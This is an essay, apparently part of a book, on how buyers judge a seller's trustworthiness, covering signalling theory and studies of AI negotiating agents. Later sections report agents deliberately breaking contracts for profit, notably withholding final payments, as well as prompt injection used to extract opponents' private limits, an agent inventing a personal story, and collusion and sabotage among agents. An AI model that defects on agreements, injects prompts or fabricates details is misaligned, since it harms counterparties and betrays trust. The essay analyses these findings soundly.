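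The Amsterdam experiment suggests that promises themselves have some effect on cooperation. Cooperation rose sharply when players could make promises, even though the researchers had assigned similar people to each kind of contact. Players classified as selfish by a separate test were at least as likely to promise as the others (86% compared with 74%), and they kept 84% of their promises. If promising were mainly a habit of generous people, the selfish players should have promised less.

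### Rapport and its dark side

A conversation can also change how people act without changing what they expect from each other. Drolet and Morris tested whether this happens through rapport, a shared state of interest and goodwill that shows in matching gestures and expressions.

In their first experiment, 134 business students played the two sides in a strike that cost both sides more each day. They exchanged written wage offers without speaking. Pairs who sat facing each other settled after 8.2 days on average, while pairs who sat side by side and could not look at each other took 12.9 days. The wages they agreed on were about the same. Unlike the players who met silently for ten seconds in Amsterdam, these negotiators could watch each other react to a series of offers, which may be why seeing a face helped.

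In the second experiment, 21 pairs of students chatted for a few minutes in person or by speakerphone, then played a prisoner's dilemma they had not expected. Both players cooperated in 7 of the 11 pairs that met in person and in 2 of the 10 that used the speakerphone. Rapport, as rated by the students and by judges who watched silent recordings, statistically accounted for the difference, but good mood did not. Students who met in person did not expect significantly more cooperation from their partners than those who used the speakerphone.

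This seems to conflict with the Amsterdam result, in which optimism about the partner explained most of the gain. But the students had little reason to assess each other, because they did not know they would have to make a decision. With so few pairs, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in expectations. Rapport and type detection may both matter, and detection may matter more when people know what is at stake.

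Rapport is less helpful when honesty would end the negotiation. In *The Dark Side of Rapport* (2011), Jap, Robertson and Hamilton ran three experiments in which the two sides' basic needs conflicted, so they could reach a deal only if somebody lied or otherwise behaved unethically. Negotiators with high rapport were more likely to do so, whether the rapport came from meeting in person or from a short exercise beforehand.

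High rapport also brought more trust and satisfaction, so a negotiator could feel good about a partner who was lying. When the researchers reminded negotiators that their actions could affect their reputation, misconduct fell but the trust and satisfaction remained. The earlier findings that people are more honest in person may therefore hold only when an honest deal is possible. A friendly conversation is weak evidence that a seller has the goods if admitting they don't would lose the sale.

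### Being watched and being recognized

People may also behave better because someone can see them. Yageta (2021), in *Watching, being watched, and human interactions*, separated the effect of seeing from that of being seen by switching webcams on or off during a trust game. The 249 students could not speak or gesture. Senders started with 1,000 yen, and any money they passed on was tripled, as in the 2020 trust game.

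Watching a partner and being watched each made people more trusting and more generous in return. With both cameras on, the two effects roughly added up. Compared with pairs who had no cameras, these pairs had about twice as many senders who passed on everything and about twice as many receivers who split the earnings equally.

The silent meeting in Amsterdam had no such effect, probably because everyone there knew that their partner would eventually see them, whereas Yageta's students remained anonymous if their cameras were off. Being on camera may therefore have mattered because a fellow student might later recognize the player. Yageta and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an earlier experiment by Bohnet and Frey. But the chance of being recognized can't be the only reason, because students who could see their partner without being seen also became more trusting and generous.

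Eye contact may help people cooperate in person in a way that ordinary video does not. Nieken and Reuscher fitted 204 people with eye-tracking glasses while they talked in teams of three, either in person or by video. Among the teams that met in person, those whose members made eye contact more often went on to cooperate more. There was no such link on video, where people could not easily tell who was looking at whom. The researchers did not control how much people looked at each other, so teams that were already getting on well may have made more eye contact.

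### What a substitute has to do

Agents don't need to reproduce all of this. Rapport, for instance, can make a negotiation easier and more pleasant, but it does little to protect a buyer from lies. A buyer who has to pay a stranger up front needs something that can do four other things.

- **Revealing type.** The buyer needs evidence that honest sellers can produce much more easily than dishonest ones. Matching a human first impression would not be hard, but it would not be enough to move the buyer from 60% to 71%.
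- **Binding the promise.** Guilt and the wish to keep one's word affect the person who makes a promise. When an agent makes it, the substitute has to affect whoever decides whether to ship.
- **Supporting honest disclosure.** The buyer and seller may both gain by revealing what they have, need or can afford. They need a way to check each other's claims, and some assurance that the other side won't exploit what they reveal.
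- **Identifying someone to hold to account.** The buyer needs to know which person or company stands behind the agent, and that it can't escape the consequences by changing the agent's name.

A way to commit can sometimes make up for knowing little about someone's character. In an Amsterdam experiment by He and colleagues, three pairs who had to meet in silence swapped identity cards before making their choices. The swap told them little about each other's character, but each now held something the other would want back. The researchers left these pairs out of the analysis because the pairs had found a way to commit themselves without speaking.

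## What makes a signal hard to fake?

A buyer who has to pay first needs a sign that honest sellers give and dishonest ones don't. Words alone can sometimes provide one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies messages that take no money or effort to send, from someone who knows something to someone who has to act on what they hear. It shows that these messages can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

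### How much can cheap talk convey?

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example from hiring. A firm has a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant, Sally, knows how able she is. Suppose the easy job would bore her if she is able, and the demanding one would overwhelm her if she isn't. She has no reason to lie, so the firm can take her word. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her work, she wants it whatever her ability. The firm then learns nothing from her claim to be able, because she would make it either way.

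Many cases fall in between. Suppose a seller knows the condition of a used camera on a scale from 0 to 100, and every value is equally likely. The seller would like the buyer to think the camera is 10 points better than it is, but no more than that, because a disappointed buyer would send it back. An exact number is useless, because if the buyer subtracts 10 from whatever the seller says, the seller will add 20.

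Vaguer words can still work. Let "poor" mean anything below 30 and "good" anything above. A buyer who hears "poor" assumes the average for that range, which is 15, and a buyer who hears "good" assumes 65. The seller of a camera rated 25 would like the buyer to believe 35. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so the seller does better by admitting that the camera is poor. The only lie available is too big to be worth telling. If the seller wanted to exaggerate by just 2 points, the two could use as many as five categories. At 25 points or more, no message would mean anything. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the result.)

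*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) provides evidence of this kind of talk from millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and colleagues argue that some sellers use round prices to show that they will take less for a quick sale. Any seller can list a round price, but a patient seller has no reason to send that signal because it brings in lower offers.

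In theory, a seller's promise to deliver conveys no information, like Sally's claim when she wants the better-paid job regardless. Promises did better than this in the experiments on face-to-face talk, and Farrell and Rabin also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. But a buyer who relies on this is relying on the seller's conscience, which the buyer can't see.

### Spence's condition

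If words are not enough, the seller can do something expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when this helps. In its simplest example, less able workers produce 1 unit of value and more able workers produce 2. Employers can't tell them apart, but they can see how much education each worker has. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker, who finds studying easier, only one half.

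Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*, which is less than 1 if *y* is above 1. A more able worker ends up with 2 − *y*/2, which is more than 1 if *y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

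A signal separates honest from dishonest senders only if honest senders gain more from being believed than the signal costs them, and dishonest senders gain less. A high cost alone doesn't meet this condition, and once the condition is met, a higher cost doesn't make the signal more informative. In Spence's example, requiring 1.9 units of education costs able workers almost twice as much as requiring 1 unit, but employers learn no more from it.

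### A burned fee and a deposit

The pay-first example fails Spence's condition if the seller's signal is to spend money on something with no other purpose, such as advertising that only shows it can afford the expense. An honest seller earns 20 euros from the sale, so it can afford to spend at most 20 on the signal. A cheat keeps the whole 100 and would spend up to that much, so it can match any fee an honest seller would pay. A fee of 50 euros would make things worse, because only a cheat would be willing to pay it.

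The fee can separate honest sellers from cheats if honest sellers expect to make more sales. Suppose buyers exclude a cheat after one bad sale. The cheat still earns 100 euros in total, while an honest seller earns 20 euros per sale. The honest seller needs at least five sales to afford a fee of 100 euros, and at exactly five both sellers break even. With six, any fee between 100 and 120 euros leaves the honest seller with a profit and the cheat with a loss. If each sale is worth 10% less than the one before because the seller has to wait for it, the minimum needed to cover the 100-euro fee rises from five sales to seven.

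This also assumes that a dishonest seller cheats at the first opportunity. A more patient one could deliver four times, keep the fifth payment, and collect 180 euros, easily covering the fee. The fee doesn't prevent this, because the seller loses it whether or not they deliver.

A deposit avoids both problems. The seller hands over 110 euros before the sale, gets it back after delivering, and loses it by cheating. Each seller's total gain is then:

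| Arrangement | Honest seller | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **No signal, one sale** | +20 | +100 |
| **Burned fee of 50 euros, one sale** | −30 | +50 |
| **Burned fee of 110 euros, six sales expected** | +10 | −10 |
| **Deposit of 110 euros, one sale** | +20 | −10 |

The deposit costs the honest seller almost nothing. At 5% annual interest, tying up 110 euros for two weeks costs about 21 cents.

A deposit of just over 80 euros would be enough to deter a seller who has the goods from cheating, but a swindler with nothing to ship will stay away only if the deposit is more than 100 euros. These figures assume that every cheat loses the deposit and no honest seller does. If some cheating goes unnoticed, the deposit has to be larger.

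### Does honesty have to be wasteful?

Biologists have argued for decades over whether honest signals have to be wasteful, like the burned fee. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is believable because it is a burden. A weak male could not survive with one, so a peahen who sees the tail can trust that its owner is healthy. Zahavi called this the handicap principle, and he thought every signal had to burden its sender, even wastefully, to be reliable. Many biologists were skeptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which a given display burdens a weak male more than a strong one. Grafen concluded that the model vindicated Zahavi, and most of the field agreed.

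Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that the waste is unnecessary. In their simplest model, an animal of quality *q* chooses a signal *s* and pays a cost of

*D*(*q*, *s*) = 0 if *s* ≤ *q*, and ∞ if *s* > *q*.

If animals can claim any quality up to their true one without harm, but die if they exaggerate, every animal signals its true quality and none is harmed. The deposit works the same way, since the penalty keeps sellers honest even though no honest seller ever pays it. Lachmann and colleagues proved that milder penalties can also keep signals honest with almost no harm to honest signallers, provided the penalty rises steeply enough for claims just above the truth.

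*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) argues that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. Signals in it are honest because bluffing would cost weak males more than they would gain, regardless of the cost to strong males. Zahavi suggested something similar in 1977, but biologists took it for another version of the handicap principle. Penn and Számadó consider it a separate and better idea, nearly identical to Spence's. They add that a signal can also be honest if it costs everyone the same but honest senders benefit more from being believed. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the mathematics and finds that the cost to an honest sender can be zero, or even negative, without making the signal less reliable.

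The table shows that the critics are right about the logic. The deposit and the 110-euro fee both keep out a seller who would cheat at the first opportunity, but only the fee costs the honest seller anything. But *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* points out that models in which cost keeps signals honest show only that this could happen in nature, and the same is true of the critics' models.

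Sometimes even honest signals harm the sender. A chick that begs loudly may attract predators however hungry it is, and Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest senders can't avoid the harm in such cases. They compare sparrows with peacocks to explain when a signal needs to be hard to produce. A male sparrow's black bib shows how well he can fight, and it is easy to grow. The signal still works because other sparrows can test it by coming closer or starting a fight, and they attack birds that fight worse than their bibs suggest. A peahen needs a signal that is hard to produce because she can't check a male's genes before mating, or punish him years later if the chicks are weak.

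Punishing false signals has another advantage over making signals hard to produce. When a signal is believable because it is hard to make, every sender has a reason to look for an easier way to make it. For example, long, careful letters to a supplier were once evidence of effort, but a language model now writes them in seconds. A sender can't reduce a penalty that somebody else imposes. But punishment depends on what the receiver thinks the sender claimed, so a misunderstanding can hurt an honest sender, and steeper penalties increase the harm.

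### Testing the theory on people

Few experiments separate the cost of honesty from the cost of cheating. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports one with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a sender of high or low quality chose between two symbols, and a receiver who could not see the sender's quality decided whether to give the sender a prize. Every sender wanted the prize, worth 1,200 forints. The receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

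The researchers varied how much more one symbol cost than the other. In some games the two symbols cost the same. In others, the more expensive symbol cost every sender an extra 1,500 forints, more than the prize was worth. In the games that met Spence's condition, it cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 but high-quality senders only 200. They separately varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints to use that symbol, used it for free, or received 100 forints for using it.

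| Extra cost of the expensive symbol | Honest signals | Receivers' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 49% | 48% |
| **Same for all senders** | 56% | 52% |
| **Higher for low-quality senders** | 71% | 58% |

Honesty stayed between 57% and 60%, with no significant difference whether high-quality senders paid to use the symbol, used it for free or received money. This supports the critics of the handicap principle, though Számadó is one of the most prominent of them.

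Even when the incentives were right, receivers did only 8 percentage points better than a coin toss. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders were avoiding the expensive symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders were using it. Senders and receivers had to learn what the symbols meant by trial and error over 20 rounds, so a seller's deposit would probably work better if the seller told the buyer what it was for.

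### Signals that the body gives away

Some signals are hard to fake because of a physical constraint. Biologists call such a signal an index. For example, a small toad apparently can't croak as deeply as a large one. For a buyer, the equivalent would be evidence that only a seller with the goods could produce, such as a photograph of the item next to a code the buyer had just chosen, although image generators have made such photographs easier to fake.

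As that example suggests, a constraint may hold only until someone finds a way around it. It can also be hard for biologists to tell whether a constraint exists. Some think weak red deer stags physically can't roar like strong ones, while others think they could but that doing so would harm them more than it helped. Penn and Számadó therefore recommend calling a signal a "putative" index until someone has demonstrated the constraint. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that even indices depend on trade-offs between what a signaller gains and loses. The distinction may matter little to a buyer, as long as a cheat either can't produce the signal or would lose more than it gained by doing so.

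The economist Robert Frank applied a similar idea to character in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions can commit people to actions that would otherwise not be in their interest. In one of his examples, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase. Taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so the thief can count on a purely self-interested owner to let the matter go. But a thief who can see in advance that the owner would get angry enough to sue anyway will leave the briefcase alone, and the owner never loses the $300.

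Guilt can protect a buyer in the same way. A seller who would feel worse about cheating than about losing 80 euros will deliver. If the buyer can tell that the seller has such a conscience, the seller gets a sale that a known cheat would not, so the conscience is profitable. Frank argued that people often can tell, because emotions show in blushes, tone of voice, and facial muscles that few people can move at will.

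But this also rewards people who look honest without being honest. They get the same sales and keep the 100 euros. Actors can cry on demand, and a practiced swindler may seem more sincere than a nervous honest seller. If such people do well, others will copy them, and looking honest will gradually stop being evidence of honesty.

Frank accepted that some cheats would always survive, but thought they would do worse as they became more common. Suppose a buyer can spend 5 euros to find out for certain whether a seller is honest, and a share *h* of sellers are. A buyer who checks, and pays only honest sellers, expects to gain 40*h* − 5 euros. A buyer who pays without checking expects 140*h* − 100. Checking is therefore better than paying unchecked when fewer than 95% of sellers are honest. Cheats do well above that level, because buyers stop checking, and badly below it, because buyers start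 again, so honest and dishonest sellers can coexist.

This reply works only if buyers can detect cheats fairly reliably without spending much time or money. Strangers who meet face to face usually detect cheats only slightly better than chance. Frank's theory is more plausible for friends and colleagues, who have seen each other tested many times. A buyer has much less protection against a skilled mimic they have never met.

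### Mimicry and the signs of trustworthiness

*Trust in Signs* (2001), by the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta, focuses on the problem of mimicry, in which someone displays the sign of a quality without having it. The paper argues that people deciding whether to trust someone can't observe qualities such as honesty or loyalty, so they have to rely on visible signs and judge whether those signs are genuine. For example, someone might open the door to a meter reader because of the uniform, which an impostor could also wear.

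They apply Spence's condition to each sign. The best signs are easy to show for people who have the quality and very hard for people who don't. Someone who grew up in a town knows its streets, nicknames and old quarrels without trying, while an impostor would have to study them. A uniform is a poor sign because it costs a burglar about as much as it costs the gas company. Gambetta and Heather Hamill later used these ideas in *Streetwise* (2005) to study taxi drivers in New York and Belfast, who have to decide quickly whether a passenger might rob or attack them.

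A sign can still be useful if some cheats manage to copy it. Suppose the buyer thinks 60% of sellers are honest, all of them show a certain sign, and so do a share *m* of the cheats. After seeing the sign, the buyer should put the chance of honesty at

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40*m*).

This stays above the 71% the buyer needs as long as *m* is below 60%, so the buyer can tolerate quite a lot of mimicry.

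*m* may not stay constant, because the more buyers rely on a sign, the more a cheat gains by learning to copy it. A human swindler has to practice an accent or a sincere manner, and most people will never do it well. But if the sign consists of text or images, one cheat can work out how to produce it and others can use the same method the next day.

A cheat can also pose as a well-known honest seller by copying the name, logo or signature that buyers recognize, instead of earning a good reputation. A reputation therefore protects buyers only to the extent that these identifiers are hard to copy.

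### Three questions to ask about a signal

A buyer can test any proposed signal by asking who could send it falsely, what it would cost them, and who would find out. Here are four signals from the pay-first example:

| Signal | Who could send it falsely? | What would it cost them? | Who would find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise to ship on Friday** | Any seller | Nothing | The buyer, after paying |
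| **Photograph of the goods** | Anyone with an image generator | Almost nothing | The buyer, if nothing arrives |
| **Warehouse receipt** | A forger, or a seller with a friend at the warehouse | A forgery or a bribe | A buyer who calls the warehouse, unless the staff are in on it |
| **Deposit of 110 euros** | Any seller with 110 euros | 110 euros | Whoever decides whether the goods arrived |

The cost of faking a signal depends on who is cheating. István Zachar, a critic of the handicap principle, says in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* that we should ask what faking a signal would cost "this person, in terms of what else they could have done". Some animals exaggerate their sexual displays when they are close to death, because they have little future left to protect. Similarly, a company's reputation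 may have kept it honest for twenty years, but if it is about to go bankrupt, it has little to lose by taking payment for goods it will never send. A deposit that somebody else already holds would still deter it.

The buyer also has to discover the fraud in time, or at least be able to do something afterwards. A buyer who discovers it after the seller has vanished can't punish anyone. A deposit solves this by putting the money out of the seller's reach before the sale, but the buyer then has to trust whoever holds it.

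## Do an AI agent's words, warmth and promises tell the other side anything?

Most messages between agents are ordinary text with no deposit backing them. Their tone depends largely on the sending agent's system prompt, a set of instructions that its principal writes beforehand and the counterparty normally can't see.

Text like this fails Spence's condition because a cheat's agent can write as fluently and warmly as an honest seller's, at the same negligible cost. A buyer who thought 60% of sellers were honest before reading a charming message should therefore still think so afterwards. Even a correct judgment of the agent may not last, because the seller can rewrite the agent's prompt between the promise and the delivery.

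### When good writing stops being evidence

Employers on Freelancer.com, a website where businesses hire people for one-off jobs, lost a written signal in this way after ChatGPT appeared. Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied the site's market for coding work, where workers apply with a short proposal and a price, usually between $30 and $250. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fit the job, and click data to see how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

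Before language models became common, a well-tailored proposal helped a worker get hired. An improvement of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average proposal to one in the top sixth, raised the worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it came from workers who put in more effort, and those workers were more likely to finish the job.

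Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would complete the job. Among proposals written with an AI tool that the site launched in April 2023, the better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had put in less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if proposals conveyed no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This was partly because able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost to cheaper bids once they couldn't show their ability. Honest sellers face the same problem, because a fraudulent seller who never ships has lower costs and can underbid them. The simulated loss to the market as a whole was small, at about 1% of the total gains from trade.

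A second study of the same site, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), compared workers who got the AI tool with those who didn't. It found that access to the tool made cover letters more tailored, while the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The correlation fell immediately, and it fell more among experienced employers, who turned to work histories instead.

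A work history may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the information employers could see on a worker's profile, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. But they inferred ability partly from the effort workers put into proposals, so a history could still be evidence of something else, such as reliability.

### What warmth buys

Warmth still affects how agents negotiate with each other, even though it takes no effort to produce. The evidence comes from the MIT-led competition in which one contestant used prompt injection, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). For the competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other in three settings: the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. This produced about 120,000 negotiations,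 all using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

Another language model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasized warmth, meaning friendliness, empathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often and left a better impression on their opponents. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, they also earned more points, because fewer of their negotiations broke down. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more.

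A counterparty could therefore infer from an agent's warmth that it would probably settle and might settle for less. That inference is reliable only until principals find out about it. A contestant could write a prompt that combined a kind manner with a firm price limit, and the winning agent did combine traditional negotiation preparation with techniques specific to AI.

The competition did not test whether warm agents are more trustworthy, because the agents only had to reach deals and never had to carry them out. This also makes the good impressions slightly worrying, since the agents that gave the ratings were responding to a tone somebody had chosen to win a prize. Their ratings correlated moderately with those of people who negotiated against the agents (*r* = 0.54), so people may respond to the same tone.

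Prompt injection got some opponents to reveal their private positions, and such a leak is closer to a human cue. If a seller's agent reveals that it would accept 85 euros, the buyer may believe it because the seller did not mean to disclose it. If that figure is real, the honest seller has lost most of the profit. But a seller who expects the attack can put a false minimum of 95 euros in the agent's prompt for the buyer to find. Neither outcome helps the buyer judge whether the goods will arrive.

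### Two markets run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real belongings, unlike the MIT competition, where nobody owned the chair. The company set up the market in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Its language model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

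The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to hand over the goods. People rated the deals at around 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran the same market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of the four markets, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus users completed about two more deals than Haiku users. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

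People did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. If principals can't tell from the results how good their own agent is, a counterparty who sees only a few messages is even less likely to.

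Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. Anthropic's experiment had only 69 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Anthropic also notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompts affected how their agents performed.

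The instructions changed how agents wrote. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent wrote about wiping away a tear while it bargained for the folding bike. Another agent apologized for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place and now had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation". The model made up the move, and Anthropic thinks Claude was playing the part of a person online. A reader might take an incidental detail like this for a cue about the other side because it seems to serve no purpose.

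Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. Given any two of those books, agents were right 61% of the time about which one their person preferred, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, rather than because they traded badly.

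An agent that knows little about its principal can't reveal much about the principal's character to the other side, however openly it talks.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Both projects measured how well agents bargained, so a counterparty who knows the model may still need to know the principal's instructions to judge whether the agent will keep a promise. Project Deal did not test promise-keeping. The people who had to hand over the goods were colleagues who would see each other again, and Anthropic had told them the exchanges would go ahead. The published summary of Project Swap does not report a test of promise-keeping either.

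### What agents do once they have a contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tests whether agents keep their agreements in ContractSim, a simulated catering business. A customer who wants pizza, pasta and soup negotiates with a caterer who buys the ingredients and makes them. They have up to 50 rounds to negotiate prices, deliveries and payments in ordinary language. The contract then runs for eleven weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks and the caterer delivers in the five even-numbered ones, so the last payment comes after the last delivery.

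The game includes some of the problems a real caterer would have. In the hardest versions, ingredient prices change at random, suppliers deliver as little as half of an order, and stock spoils. Only the caterer sees these problems, so when a delivery falls short, the customer can't tell whether the caterer was unlucky or acted in bad faith.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate with each other. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. They did worst when supply was most uncertain. In one such version of the negotiation, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Agents rarely added clauses for what happens after a shortfall unless the researchers told them to.

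To study performance separately, the researchers wrote 180 contracts of their own and gave them to the agents to carry out. The partner was a program. In the most revealing games, it kept to the contract until the agent broke it. Agents often did. The results for caterers were:

| Caterer | Games in which it broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 41.7% | $53.90 |
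| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 28.9% | $54.70 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 16.1% | $40.70 |
| **Program that tries to comply** | 2.8% | $49.00 |

The program's 2.8% is roughly the rate that bad luck alone would produce. Claude and GPT earned more than the program, which Sajja and colleagues attribute to the two models' defections. Gemini broke the fewest contracts of the three models but earned less than the program. In one game, Claude, playing a caterer, delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

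As the customer, GPT broke the contract in 90% of games, more often than either of the other models. It typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived, when the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return.

Agents kept defecting at similar rates when the chance of being able to fulfill the contract rose from 55% to 95%, so the difficulty of fulfilling contracts does not explain these results. A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' defections as deliberate, but only 55.6% of caterers'. Caterers have to plan purchases under uncertainty, so many of their failures may have been mistakes. This distinction matters when designing remedies, because a penalty can deter deliberate breaches but won't improve an agent's planning.

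The agents were better at protecting themselves. Against a program that never paid or never delivered, they responded in kind in 89.5% to 100% of games. Claude was sometimes slow to do so, and as a caterer it lost an average of $19.60 before it gave up.

### One added instruction

All of these agents were instructed to maximize their own profit or utility, and none was told to honor the contract. An agent that skips the last payment is arguably doing what its principal asked, so the 90% figure is weak evidence that a model is dishonest by nature. The figure does show that a written contract barely constrains an agent whose principal cares only about money.

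Sajja and colleagues repeated the games with prompts that either told the agent not to break the contract first or described an incentive, such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again. Defection fell from between 16% and 90% of games to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Frequent defection had also appeared when the researchers changed the business from catering to hotel cleaning or AI hosting, so the original result did not depend on the catering setting.

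Honesty reduced earnings with both kinds of instruction. Customers' earnings fell toward those of the complying program, and caterers earned substantially less than that program did. A principal who wants the most profit from a single deal therefore has a reason to leave the instruction out, so the researchers conclude that trustworthy trade between agents will probably need outside institutions.

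This affects how far the results of Project Deal and Project Swap generalize. Instructions had little effect on how well agents haggled but a very large effect on whether they kept a contract. A buyer who pays first depends most on the seller's agent keeping the contract, which is also the behavior the seller can most easily change.

In the experiments on face-to-face talk, people who had personally given their word became more likely to cooperate. ContractSim can't show whether negotiating and promising would make AI agents more likely to comply, because its agents received a finished contract and a prompt falsely stating that they had negotiated it. Even if doing so had that effect, a seller could get around it by having one agent negotiate and a fresh one carry out the deal.

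### When the buyer can't see the instructions

Suppose the seller's agent in the pay-first example behaves like the Claude caterer and delivers 58% of the time when it has no instruction to keep its contracts. Assume that with the instruction it delivers 87% of the time, the worst result ContractSim found for agents with such guidance. Treating every broken contract as a failure to deliver is harsh, since breaking a catering contract can mean one late tray of pasta. On average, a buyer who pays 100 euros loses about 18 euros if the agent lacks the instruction and gains about 22 if it has it.

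The two agents may write identical messages, so the buyer has to guess how many sellers include the instruction. If a share *g* of them do, the chance of delivery is

0.58 + 0.29*g*.

Paying makes sense when this reaches 71%, which requires *g* to be at least about 46%. If *g* is lower, the buyer should refuse every seller, including those who told their agents to be honest.

Asking the agent whether it has the instruction won't settle the matter, because a seller who left it out can just as easily tell the agent to claim that it has one. Good behavior early in a deal is not much help either. GPT customers kept to the contract in 83% of their turns, about what an agent would score by making five of its six payments and skipping the last. A caterer who received those five payments on time would reasonably have expected the sixth.

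### Is a familiar model more predictable than a stranger?

There is a good argument that agents should be easier to trust than people. A buyer who knows which model a seller uses can test it in hundreds of trial deals before paying, which nobody can do with a stranger. Millions of people may use the same model, so evidence about its behavior accumulates far faster than evidence about any one seller. The model also has no bad moods, debts or grudges of its own.

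Models can differ enough that it helps to know which one an agent uses. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction in which each bidder's best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth to them. One model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one, although the second model's other bids were close. A counterparty who knew which of the two it faced could predict almost perfectly whether a bid was exact.

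But knowing which model an agent uses is not enough to predict its behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol broke contracts in 90% of games as a customer and 29% as a caterer, and a few added sentences cut defection sharply. Behavior is stable only for a particular model, with a particular prompt, in a particular kind of situation. Changing any one of these could make earlier tests misleading.

Tests also go out of date. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model when Project Deal ran in December 2025, but by the time of ContractSim the following year, researchers were testing Opus 5. Even developers are cautious about predicting how their current models will behave around other agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and says "we know very little" about how agents behave together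 in complex, real-world settings. If thousands of sellers use a model with the same weakness, it could also fail all of their buyers at once, whereas strangers who cheat do so for their own separate reasons.

The argument would be much stronger if developers built into a model some conduct that principals could not override. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. That concerns how hard an agent should bargain, but a developer could also train a model to keep its agreements. A buyer who knew which model the seller's agent runs on would then know something about the agent that the seller couldn't quietly change. The three models in ContractSim had no such limit, or at least none that held when they were instructed to maximize profit.

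For now, people can predict a familiar model better than a stranger only if they also know its prompt. A buyer with access to the model and prompt could test the seller's agent and estimate how it will behave better than a handshake would allow. The seller would have to prove which model and prompt the agent was running, and that it would still be running them at shipping time.

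## Can proof of identity and reputation replace knowing someone?

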